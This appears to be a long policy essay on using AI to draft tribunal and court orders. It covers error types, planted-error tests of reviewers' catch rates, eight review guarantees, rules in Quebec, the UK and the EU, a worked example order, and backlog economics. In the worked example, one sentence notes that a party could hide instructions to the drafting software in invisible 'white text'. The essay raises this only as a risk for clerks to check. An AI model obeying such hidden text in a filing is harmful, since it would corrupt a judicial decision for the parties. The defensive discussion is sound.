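Some errors are visible to anyone who reads the draft carefully, while others look perfectly normal until the reviewer opens the file.

| Error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | The reasons accept the excuse for a delay, but the order refuses more time | The draft |
| Impossible date or odd citation | The judgment is dated before the appeal | The draft |
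| Invented case with a normal-looking citation | A tax tribunal decision that does not exist | A legal database |
| Wrong fact | The draft says the claimant missed two deadlines, but she missed one | The file |
| Omitted argument | The claimant said she never received the letter, and the draft does not mention it | Both sides' submissions |
| Softened fact | The doctor wrote "cannot climb stairs", and the draft says "has some difficulty with stairs" | The doctor's report |

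The last two are particularly hard to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Every sentence in a draft that omits an argument may be true. To find an omission, the reviewer has to know what should be there, as *For the record* points out about medical notes. A judge may remember the missing argument, but only if they read both sides' papers before the draft.

Omissions also seem more common than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of 100 clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which two contained inventions and 25 left out relevant information. If drafts of tribunal decisions follow the same pattern, a reviewer who looks only for false statements could miss the more common problem.

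Some omissions are harmless, because a good summary leaves things out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI-drafted notes. When six doctors wrote notes for the same patients by hand, they left out the same items 58 percent of the time, which suggests that many were minor. The invention was more serious, because the draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

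### Why catch rates may fall as drafts improve

Better software makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an improved model makes serious errors in 20 of 1,000 drafts instead of 50, but reviewers catch only 50 percent of those errors instead of 80 percent. The court would issue ten wrong orders in both cases.

One reason is that people stop looking for what they seldom find. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error, a judge who reviews ten drafts a day will see one error every two working days on average. At 0.5 percent, that becomes about one every 20 working days, and a judge who misses half of them will notice one only every 40 working days. Missed errors seldom come to light, so the drafts will seem better than they are.

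The remaining errors may also be harder to see. An early model might invent a case with an absurd name, which a judge would notice at once. A better model might cite a real case but overstate what the court decided, and the judge would have to read the case to find out.

Limited evidence suggests that people check more after finding errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But students who check more are also likely to find more errors, and the survey relied on students' own reports of how they check.

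In the default judgment study, both groups of students caught only half of the six defects in the chain of title (the record of who has owned the debt), which were the rarest defects in the test. They caught more than 90 percent of the 32 defects involving the date of the last payment or the time limit for suing. Rarity could explain the gap, but difficulty could explain it equally well, because checking the chain of title takes more reasoning.

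Researchers sometimes treat the decline as established. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a workshop where participants were told that people find an AI system's errors very hard to detect because organisations only use systems that perform very well, but this was given as background for an exercise rather than as a finding. Evidence from Virginia points the other way, since the influence of the algorithm's recommendations fell as judges got used to it. A long trial that varied the error rate in drafts and kept their difficulty constant would be a much better test.

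### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A superficial review can satisfy many people without catching any errors, so a court cannot rely on public dissatisfaction to reveal that its reviewers are missing them. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed this gap, even when the review was minimal, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed it.

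A more direct method is to plant errors. Someone who knows the file puts an error into a draft, passes the draft to a reviewer in the normal way, and records whether the reviewer finds the error. If the reviewer misses it, the court removes it before the order goes out. Liu and colleagues used planted errors to test software that checks citations, and the same method works on people.

Suppose a reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent, but luck could have raised or lowered it. The standard error, which measures the likely size of that effect, is

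√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.068

The usual 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.068 ≈ 0.62 to 0.88

An exact calculation, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 59 to 87 percent. The true catch rate could therefore be roughly 60 to 88 percent. In the example of 1,000 drafts with 50 serious errors, that range would leave between six and 20 wrong orders. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side would take about 290 planted errors.

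Planting errors too often makes a test of reviewers unrealistic, because a reviewer who finds one in every few drafts will start looking for the next. Planting 40 errors at a realistic rate of one in every 20 drafts would take 800 drafts. A court could test several reviewers and combine their results, but a good average could hide a reviewer who misses almost every error.

The court also has to weigh the catch rate against false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every error. Some of the test drafts therefore need to be correct, so that the court can count how often the reviewer objects to them.

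The choice of errors can change the result even more than chance does. Suppose the 40 planted errors were 20 invented cases and 20 omitted arguments, and the reviewer found all the invented cases but only half of the omissions. The overall catch rate would still be 75 percent. If nine in ten of the serious errors in real drafts were omissions, the reviewer would catch only

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

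of them. A court therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and an estimate of how often each kind occurs in its own drafts.

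## What review and sign-off must guarantee

A review procedure for machine-drafted orders has to ensure that reviewers catch errors and, separately, that the judge decides the case. It also has to leave evidence of both that someone else can check. The judge's signature proves neither, and a high catch rate shows only that reviewers find most errors.

### Eight guarantees

1. *The judge read the primary material.* A judge who reads only a machine's summary cannot know what it left out. A log that shows the judge opened the documents is weak evidence, because people open files without reading them. A note in which the judge relies on a detail missing from the summary is stronger.
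2. *The judge reached the result before seeing a draft.* Otherwise the draft may pull the judge towards its own answer. The evidence is a short note of the result and the reasons, which the system saves with the time before it produces a draft. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, many people who decided first still abandoned the right answer after seeing a wrong one, so the judge should also explain any difference between the note and the signed order.
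3. *Someone opened every authority and traced every factual statement to the file.* This prevents invented cases and wrong dates. Each citation and fact needs a link to its source and the name of the person who read the passage, because a link can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence. A clerk can do this work, but the drafting software cannot be the final check on itself.
4. *The decision answers each party's main arguments.* An omitted argument leaves no trace in a draft. The judge or a clerk therefore lists the arguments from the parties' own documents before reading the draft, and later notes which paragraph answers each one.
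5. *The judge could reject the draft at little cost.* Suppose a judge has two hours to review 12 drafts, or ten minutes each, and writing an order from scratch takes 40 minutes. Rejecting one draft uses up the time for four others, which is a strong reason to approve it. The evidence is how often judges change or reject drafts. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error, the chance that 100 drafts contain none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so a judge who signs 100 in a row unchanged has almost certainly missed something.
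6. *Confidential material stayed protected.* A claimant's medical report should not end up in a public chatbot. The evidence is a log showing that the judge used only an approved tool, and a contract that settles where the data goes and whether the supplier may train on it.
7. *A record of the tool's use exists.* It should contain the tool's version, the prompts, the documents supplied, the first draft and the signed order. Without one, an appeal court that finds a false citation has to guess where it came from, as Opperman did in *FJL v TGO*. The software should make the record automatically, since a judge writing it afterwards may forget a prompt.
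8. *Someone measures the errors that get through.* Otherwise the tribunal learns only of errors that a party notices and complains about. The evidence is a catch rate for each kind of planted error, together with a second check of a random sample of signed orders by someone who did not review them the first time.

### Quebec, the UK and Schlegel's workflow

In August 2026 the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec). The guidelines recommend that judges not use generative AI to analyse facts, weigh evidence, determine the outcome or draft any part of the reasons.

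A judge may have the software prepare a purely descriptive summary, or a chronology of events the judge has already identified, and must then check it against the source. The software may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may choose which parts matter. This distinction is hard to maintain because any summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out means deciding what matters.

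Judges may also use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written themselves, but the guidelines exclude draft judgments, which are probably what judges would most like help with. One obstacle is confidentiality. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool and that the guidelines advise them not to enter draft judgments or notes on current cases into any AI system.

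The guidelines do not mention routine orders. They allow AI for administrative tasks but not for exercising the power to decide, and a timetable might count as either. Because they recommend not using AI when in doubt, a cautious Quebec judge would write the timetable without it.

The UK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), last updated in October 2025, covers tribunals as well as courts. It makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name and says they "must always read the underlying documents". It accepts AI for summaries and administrative work, and recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify. It does not list drafting orders among either the accepted or the discouraged uses.

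Sir Colin Birss, then the lead judge for AI, added a position statement in October 2026. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools that keep data in the UK and have no web access. Blocking web access protects the file but prevents the tool from looking up its own citations online, so somebody has to check them in a legal database.

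These rules depend on the judge's self-discipline, whereas Schlegel would build the order of work into the software. After the automatic checks on a filing, every other tool stays locked until a clerk or staff lawyer certifies that they have read the pleadings and done a first analysis. The judge, who has also reviewed the record, then discusses the case with that person, sets a preliminary direction and decides whether drafting help is appropriate. The drafting tools unlock only after these steps. Finally, a model trained on the court's earlier opinions checks the draft for conflicts with them.

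A lock makes it harder to skip a step by accident, but a reviewer can still certify an analysis they have not done. Requiring a written note of the intended result would make the lock more useful, because an auditor could compare the note with the draft.

| Guarantee | Quebec guidelines | UK guidance and statement | Schlegel's workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary material read | Only the judge may assess evidence | Judges must always read the underlying documents | Clerk certifies a first analysis; judge reviews the record |
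| Result before draft | In an optional checklist | No set order in the guidance | Drafting tools stay locked until the judge sets a direction |
| Authorities and facts checked | Judge checks all generated content at the source | Judge checks accuracy before relying on it | Software checks citations and links them |
| Arguments answered | No specific rule | No specific rule in the guidance | A neutral memo sets out the arguments |
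| Cheap rejection | Optional checklist: judge can drop any suggestion without justification | No specific rule in the guidance | Judge decides whether to use drafting help |
| Confidentiality | No draft judgments, case notes or protected information | Approved tools only | Not covered |
| Record of use | Optional checklist: judge keeps a trace of the earlier analysis | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Clerk's confirmation is mandatory |
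| Errors measured | Periodic review of the guidelines | Pilots tested how much checking people need to do | Controlled testing on limited matters first |

Measurement is the least developed of the eight. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* describes a pilot in which 22 judges used nine specialised assistants, none of them authorised to draft judgments. The court's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) found that 89 percent would be comfortable continuing to use such tools, but also that the quality of specialised legal research varied and the output needed systematic checking. A judge's comfort with a tool is weak evidence of how many of its errors the judge finds.

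Elsewhere the rules are less settled. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) describes a guide for US judges, published in August 2026 by Schlegel, Rodriguez, Goddard and two co-authors, that lists drafting routine orders among the promising uses and weighing evidence among the inappropriate ones. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that South Africa's judges were still finalising a draft policy in October 2026, though one of them had already used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments. In Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, only three had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. That is a serious gap, since the false citations in Wingate's and Neals's rulings came from a clerk and an intern.

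### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" AI systems, those whose use could do serious harm. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Lawmakers included them because of the risks of bias, error and opacity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the European Commission's help site, classes software that drafts judgments or their reasoning as high-risk. It does the same for software that fills in payment orders from templates, even when nobody disputes the debt. A system for repetitive cases that extracts facts, finds similar past decisions and suggests text is also high-risk, though one that only extracted the facts could be exempt. Stuttgart's OLGA sorts cases and fills in decisions, so it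 would probably be high-risk. These examples come from draft guidelines of May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a high-risk system stays in that class even if a judge reviews its output. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the classification. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, a court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, because the appeals in the Singh case took nearly two years.

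Article 14 comes close to guaranteeing that a judge can easily reject an AI draft, but a system can have an override button that no judge has time to use. A court could therefore comply with the design rules and still miss many errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper confirms that the new date covers the administration of justice. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their makers change the design significantly, according to the provisions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

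The Commission would exempt some software that a judge uses after writing the decision, such as a tool that compares the draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft does not address, without suggesting answers. According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, Birss already does something similar. After finishing a judgment, he asks a secure version of Copilot to find internal inconsistencies, and he has clarified some wording as a result. Quebec's guidelines would not allow him to submit the draft to Copilot.

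When the judge writes first and the software checks, there is no machine draft to anchor the judge, and the software may catch an omission that a tired judge would miss. The drawback is that the judge still has to do the writing.

### Whether deciding first is enough

Schlegel's drafting tools "help express what the judge has already decided". Supporters can point out that judges have always worked this way with clerks, and that the arbitrator Peter Reynolds did the same with his trainee.

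But Reynolds gave his trainee his view of the case, not just a result. Suppose a judge types "refuse the extension" and the software writes a page explaining that the excuse was weak and the delay would harm the other side. The judge may have refused for a different reason, or for no reason he or she could defend in writing. The losing party will then base an appeal on reasons nobody held when the judge decided. The judge also avoids the discipline of explaining the refusal.

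American judges have not settled how much of a decision AI may draft. Thomson Reuters' *From bot to bench* reports on a webinar at which Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeal judge, offered a test: "If you wouldn't let a clerk do it, don't let AI do it." Many judges let clerks draft reasons, so this test would let AI draft them too. Under the seven-step procedure from the same webinar, however, the judge personally writes all findings of fact and legal conclusions.

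Deciding first is enough only if the judge decides the reasons as well as the result. Before the software drafts the order, the judge should note the conclusion on each disputed point and the ground for it. The software can then turn the notes into clear prose. If the draft contains a reason that is not in the notes, the judge must either delete it or check that it is sound and consciously adopt it. One line of notes is enough for an unopposed adjournment, but the notes for a finding that a witness lied would be nearly as long as the reasons themselves, so the judge might as well write those reasons without the software.

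An arbitration case in Quebec shows why the note is worth keeping. In April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court annulled an award by the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot, ruling that an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision to a language model. According to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, none of the precedents the award cited existed. The false citations do not prove that Jeanniot had no view of his own before using the software. A timed note could have settled that question, but it would not have corrected the citations.

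### Whether the parties should be told

The first argument against disclosing AI use is that judges have long worked without telling the parties which clerk wrote the first draft or which textbook they consulted. The UK guidance does not generally oblige them to describe their preparatory work. On this view, the soundness of the published reasons is what counts, and the parties can judge that for themselves.

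Disclosure could also do harm. A losing party who learns that AI helped with the draft may demand the prompts and then the drafts, and appeal over how the order was written instead of what it decided. Richer parties could afford more of these challenges. The prompts may also reveal a judge's passing doubts, which the secrecy of deliberations is meant to protect. Some judges would give up a useful tool to avoid these problems, and others would use it without disclosing it.

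The parties also learn very little from a bare statement that a judge "used AI", because it could refer to anything from a spelling check to the entire reasoning. The statement might reassure them too much, since minimal human review satisfied most people in the survey by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues.

These are good arguments against publishing every prompt, but weaker arguments against any disclosure to the parties. The parties know the case better than anyone, so they are the best people to notice a wrong date or a missing argument. The parties in Medpro, for example, recognised their own words in the decision. Parties will check more carefully if they know that software wrote the first draft. A clerk's help does not raise quite the same problem, because a clerk is less likely than software to describe a nonexistent case as if it were real.

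Some tribunals also ask more of the parties than of their own judges. Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, requires in its *Guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in the judicial activities* that anyone who uses AI to prepare a document declare it at the top of the first page. Its judges may not use AI to decide or to analyse evidence in their place, but they have no similar duty to declare other uses. The Civil Justice Council's reason for treating witnesses differently does not justify this difference, because neither a party's written argument nor the tribunal's reasons are evidence.

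From December 2027, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require users of listed high-risk systems to tell people when those systems help make decisions about them. The Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025 go further and would let parties know which parts of a decision were made with AI assistance.

A reasonable compromise would have three levels of disclosure. The tribunal would publish a list of the orders it drafts with AI and the checks it applies. Any decision in which AI drafted reasons or summarised evidence would say so in a sentence and tell the parties how to report a mistake. Spelling checks and searches would need no notice. The prompts and drafts would stay sealed, but an appeal court or disciplinary body could open them if a party identified a specific problem, such as a citation that does not exist. McNall's account of using Copilot in the Evans case was a few paragraphs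 long and gave nobody access to his deliberations.

### One order from file to signature

Earlier in Tom Hale's case against the warehouse, both sides had to exchange witness statements by 1 August. On 28 July the employer asked for an extension to 29 August because its site manager was ill. Hale objected. The hearing was set for 22 September, his union representative would be away from 1 to 14 September, and the employer had known about the illness since 7 July.

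A clerk confirms that Hale received the application and loads the papers into the tribunal's approved tool. The clerk also looks at the plain text that the software will receive. The UK guidance warns of "white text", which is invisible on the page but readable by a computer. A party could use it to give the software hidden instructions.

The judge reads the application, the doctor's note, Hale's email and the existing directions. She lists each side's arguments and then writes:

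> Extend to 15 August for both sides. The manager is back on the 11th, so that is enough time. The 29th is too late because Mr Hale's representative needs the statements before going away. The hearing date stays the same.

The system saves the note and unlocks the drafting tool, which produces an order and four sentences of reasons with links to the file. The judge compares the draft with her note, opens each link, and goes through her list of arguments. The draft gives a plausible but wrong date for the manager's return, 8 August, which she catches when she opens the doctor's note. The draft also does not answer Hale's point that the employer waited three weeks to apply. Her own note missed that too, so she has to think about it. She decides that the employer should have applied sooner but that a two-week extension will not harm Hale, and adds a sentence saying so.

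If the draft had been worse, she could have closed it and typed the order into a blank template without explaining why. She signs, and the system completes the record:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Order | Witness statements due 4pm, 15 August, both parties; hearing date unchanged |
| Documents read by the judge | Application, doctor's note, Mr Hale's email, directions |
| Decision noted | 31 July, 10:09 |
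| First draft | 31 July, 10:11; tool version, prompt and draft saved |
| Authorities | One procedural rule; judge opened it |
| Facts | Seven traced to the file; one corrected (return date) |
| Employer's argument | Manager's illness: accepted in part, paragraph 2 |
| Mr Hale's arguments | Representative's absence: accepted, paragraph 3. Late application: missing from draft, answered in paragraph 4 |
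| Result changed after draft | No; one reason added |
| Confidential material | Doctor's note; approved tool only |
| Notice to parties | Included, with a contact for corrections |
| Signed | 31 July, 10:24 |

The system records the times and saves the drafts, while the judge makes the entries about facts and arguments. A judge could fill in those entries without reviewing the draft, so the tribunal needs to test some orders with planted errors. Corrections are better evidence of review than ticked boxes, because an auditor can find them by comparing the first draft with the signed order.

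### A consent order

Suppose Hale and the employer had both agreed to 15 August. The judge could skip the list of arguments, because there would be no dispute to resolve, and shorten the note to "Agreed, and the hearing date stands". A fixed template can supply the procedural rule, so nobody needs to look it up each time. The tribunal's published list could replace the notice in the order itself, unless the law requires an individual notice.

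The judge still has to read the agreement and compare its terms with the draft. Software can highlight differences, but the judge should check for a term that one side never accepted, such as a penalty for lateness. If Hale has no representative, the judge should also consider whether he understood what he was agreeing to. The tribunal should keep confidentiality, the automatic record and occasional planted errors, because they add almost no work for the judge on each order. If the judge has any doubt about consent, the order goes back to the full procedure.

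### A list of cross-examination questions

A list of suggested questions needs a similar procedure. Before opening the machine's list, the judge reads both sides' statements and documents and writes down the points that need an answer. The difference is that the judge should not decide anything at this stage, because the witness has not yet given evidence.

The judge reads both passages in context for each flag. In Marsh's case, the judge would keep the flag about her door card and drop the one about when she reported the incident. The judge can drop any flag without giving a reason. The search should cover both sides' evidence, and the judge should disclose important points in time for the witness to answer them. The record shows which flags the judge kept, disclosed and asked about, but it contains no score for the witness's honesty.

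Current rules leave less room for using AI to find contradictions in the evidence than for using it to draft a timetable. Quebec's optional checklist advises judges not to ask AI to assess credibility or consistency, and finding contradictions means assessing consistency. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that prepares chronologies or searches the evidence is outside the high-risk class only if it does not analyse the material or draw conclusions from it. A tool that tells a judge which statements conflict would probably be high-risk.

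An advocate who uses such a list needs to follow only part of the procedure. The advocate must protect the client's papers, check each flag against its source and have a proper basis for any accusation, but does not need to keep an open mind about the witness or search both sides' evidence equally.

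## Whether the gains outweigh the costs

Reading the file, writing a note and opening every link all take time, and the main reason to have a machine draft orders is to save time. The argument from delay has four steps:

1. Tribunals have backlogs, and the waits harm people.
2. Writing orders and preparing hearings account for a material part of the delay.
3. AI saves time even after a judge has checked its work.
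4. The saved time shortens the waits.

The evidence for the backlog is strong. It is much thinner for the other three steps, and the conclusion needs all of them.

### The backlog

At the end of June 2026, UK tribunals had 887,000 open cases, 16 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). New cases that quarter rose 12 percent from a year earlier, but closed cases rose only 3 percent. New cases also grew faster than closed cases over the whole of 2025/26, by 11 percent compared with 4 percent, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026).

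Employment tribunals had a record 70,000 open single claims, meaning claims by one person. New single claims rose 28 percent in a year while the number closed fell 6 percent (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (Employment Law Solicitors, 2026) reports that some hearings will not take place until 2029. By then, a witness like Helen Marsh would have to remember one evening shift from years before. Long waits therefore also produce more honest discrepancies for contradiction software to flag.

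The largest backlog totals overstate how much writing tribunals have to do. GPA's *More than half a million employment tribunal cases still await resolution* (2026) gives 531,000 open employment claims at the end of March, but only 64,000 were single claims. Most of the rest were group claims, where one ruling can settle the same question for many people.

### What holds cases up

These statistics count cases but do not record how judges spend their time, so they cannot show how much of the delay comes from writing orders. The Evans case suggests that writing orders can account for only a small part of it. The two sides took ten months to exchange their arguments about the documents, and drafting the order faster with AI would not have shortened that exchange.

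More evidence is available on the criminal courts, which Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, reviewed for the government. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025, and the worst-affected courts were setting trial dates in 2030. In *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview*, Leveson calls chronic underfunding the most significant cause of the backlog. The Ministry of Justice's day-to-day budget for 2025/26 was 14 percent lower in real terms than in 2007/08. Leveson also blames more complex cases, shortages of court staff and advocates, and trouble getting prisoners to court. Court buildings need £1.3 billion of maintenance, and some courts are unusable.

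The Judiciary of England and Wales agrees about the money, and its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) names sustained underinvestment as the most significant factor. A quarter of Crown Court trials in 2025 were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date, according to the official *JiN Summary Tables* (2026). Even Sir Robert Buckland, a former justice secretary who wants AI to draft court orders, lists other causes in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025), namely a lack of courts, barristers and judges, and the time it takes to go through digital evidence by hand.

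Tribunals have no juries and few prisoners to transport, but their hearings still need a judge, a room and people able to present the case. If a room or a representative is unavailable, faster drafting won't bring the hearing forward. Faster drafting helps most with decisions made on the papers, without a hearing, where the judge's time may be the only shortage.

Even then, the gain depends on how much of the judge's time goes on drafting. If drafting takes a share *d* of working time and software cuts that by a share *s*, the same judges can handle

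1 ÷ (1 − d × s)

times as many cases. Suppose routine orders take 10 percent of a judge's time and software saves 60 percent of that. The result is 1 ÷ 0.94, or about 6 percent more cases. Employment tribunals closed 25,669 single claims in 2025/26, down from 29,127 the year before, so they would need to close 13 percent more just to get back to where they were. If drafting took 30 percent of the time, the gain would be 22 percent. A tribunal should find out which figure is closer to the truth before it buys anything.

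Preparing for hearings with AI could save time or add to it. A judge who knows which two conflicts matter can keep the hearing short, but one who works through 80 suggested questions at a minute each adds an hour and 20 minutes.

### Time saved after checking

Official claims about saved time mostly concern tasks other than drafting. In England and Wales, justice staff have used a tool called Justice Transcribe to summarise more than 800,000 meetings since October 2025, "equivalent to around 133,000 hours", or about ten minutes a meeting, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. Judges in the immigration and asylum tribunal are now trying a similar tool for their case notes. HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts and tribunals, expects AI to help with growing demand, but the uses it is exploring are transcription, summaries, search and anonymisation,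 not drafting orders, according to an infographic from HMCTS (2026).

The closest controlled evidence is the default judgment experiment, in which law students with an AI assistant were about a quarter faster per requirement. However, they answered a checklist and did not write or correct orders. In the other student experiment, highlighting saved 30 percent of the time, while summaries alone saved none. Courts in Shenzhen and Brazil report higher output with drafting tools, but their figures do not isolate the software's effect. It is therefore more cautious to plan for a time saving of a quarter than 60 percent.

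Saving one person time can also create work for someone else. If a judge signs an unclear order in five minutes, the confused claimant might send three emails that someone has to answer. A study that timed only the judge would record the time saved but miss the extra work.

### Whether saved time shortens the wait

A judge who saves eighteen minutes on each of ten orders in a row gains three hours and can use them for another case, but one who handles a single order between hearings probably gains only a longer break. Tribunals would have to group routine orders together to get much benefit. The government would also have to let tribunals keep the saved time instead of using it to justify appointing fewer judges.

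New claims may absorb the remaining gains. Sir Geoffrey Vos expects AI to make justice quicker and cheaper, as quoted in Inner Temple Library's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). But he also predicts more tribunal claims, because AI can write them for free, according to Canadian Lawyer. Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court judge, expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims from people without lawyers. He thinks the civil courts will be overwhelmed unless they automate their response, according to Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system Lord Briggs speech*.

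This may already be happening in employment tribunals. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* quotes judges warning that AI is making submissions more numerous and complex. But EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges describe the evidence on complexity as anecdotal. Claims could also be rising for other reasons. If Vos and Briggs are right, tribunals have a stronger reason to use AI, because waits would be even longer without it, but less reason to promise shorter waits than today's.

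### What the Leveson review recommends

Leveson published the second part of the review in February 2026. It contains 135 recommendations, according to the Law Society Gazette, and covers the criminal courts, not tribunals. Its main proposals for AI are:

- **Police and prosecutors:** summarising evidence, supporting decisions on whether to charge someone, and checking that case files are complete.
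- **Disclosure:** summarising the lists of material that investigators hold, and the initial details of the prosecution case.
- **Scheduling:** helping judges and staff to decide when and where the Crown Court hears each case.
- **Interpreting:** a pilot of AI interpretation, followed by use where no interpreter is available and in preliminary hearings, but not in trials or sentencing.
- **Transcription:** producing accurate transcripts more quickly and cheaply.
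- **Information and training:** explaining criminal justice to the public on the government's website, and improving the skills of staff.

Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* that Leveson wants AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making" and warns against tools that predict outcomes. Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts supports tools such as Copilot, which staff could use for everyday work including drafting documents, but it comes no closer than that to machine-drafted orders. Its official plain-language summary, *The problems in criminal courts in England and Wales*, lists no proposal for AI to draft judges' orders or suggest questions for witnesses.

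Buckland and William Rees, who works for the software company Palantir, sent Leveson's review a list of uses for technology. One use in Buckland's paper is drafting court orders with no human input, or none at the start. Leveson's own strongest warning is that prosecutors face "disaster" if they cannot use AI to get through the digital evidence in complex cases (Law360, *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI*, 2026).

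The government said in UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026) that it is piloting an AI scheduling tool at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. It also accepted Leveson's recommendation to employ more staff to progress cases, and will give every Crown Court some staff with delegated judicial powers. Tribunals could also employ more of these staff instead of using AI to draft. Staff cost more than software, but they can phone a claimant who has missed a deadline and ask why.

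In *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*, criminal justice researcher Shaun Yates (2026) finds the review far too hopeful about AI. He notes that it backs AI interpreting even though its own sources put accuracy at 80 percent for Spanish, 57 percent for Vietnamese and as little as 6 percent for some languages. Those scores will soon be out of date. Yates also objects that the courts have struggled to keep even microphones and speakers working, and that problem may last longer.

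### Gains in quality

Machine drafting might be worth having even if it didn't shorten anyone's wait. HMCTS expects AI to make services more consistent, and two people who miss the same deadline for the same reason should get the same answer. But a model can repeat the same mistake across cases, and a good judge sometimes treats two similar cases differently for a reason the draft missed. In a judgment quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the court accepted that AI may improve consistency but warned that it could limit judicial discretion.

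Drafts may also be clearer. In the trial with Pakistani judges, those who had the AI assistant wrote opinions that scored slightly higher for quality. The Texas judge Albright expects AI to help judges organise their material before hearings.

Sir Colin Birss, who has AI check his finished judgments, makes the best case for a gain in quality. The tool is not always right, but it often finds a passage that could be clearer. "It makes me produce better judgments," he said in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He added that clerks can do the same job, but the software takes seconds. Judges also use AI to suggest edits to anonymise finished judgments, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

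This use is attractive because the judge can ignore a bad suggestion and still have a complete judgment. But that is a reason to have AI check judgments, and a tribunal can get this benefit without AI drafts. Birss hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would be a step too far, and his method adds a few minutes to each judgment.

### Loss of skill and dependence on a supplier

Judges learn to reason partly by writing reasons, and new judges can practise on easy orders before they face hard ones. If software takes over the easy orders, they lose that practice. Lee, in *Seven key insights*, quotes Birss's warning that AI is unsafe for finding an answer that you "cannot recognise as correct". Using the tool may therefore weaken the skill a judge needs to use it safely.

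Supporters can reply that judges don't improve by drafting timetables they have already written hundreds of times. This argument is sound for basic orders but weaker for written reasons, because writing them is hard to separate from thinking them through. A tribunal could have new judges write everything without the software for their first year, and have all other judges write one order in ten that way. The second rule would give up a tenth of the time saved, but it would show how many mistakes judges make without the software, which the tribunal needs to know for a fair comparison.

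Dependence on a supplier is a more practical worry. The supplier may raise its price, withdraw a model or replace it with a new version. If it replaces the model, the tribunal will have measured error rates only for the old version. In many tribunals, the government is a party to the case, so it matters whether a ministry or the judges control the contract and the settings. Buckland, despite his enthusiasm, warns against the "devolve and forget" approach that earlier governments took to automated systems.

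Courts already depend on outside companies for email and electronic files, and judges can go back to writing orders by hand as long as the tribunal still has enough judges who can do it. A tribunal that had cut its staff because of the software would not have that option. A contract should therefore require notice of any change to the model and let the tribunal keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

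### Public confidence

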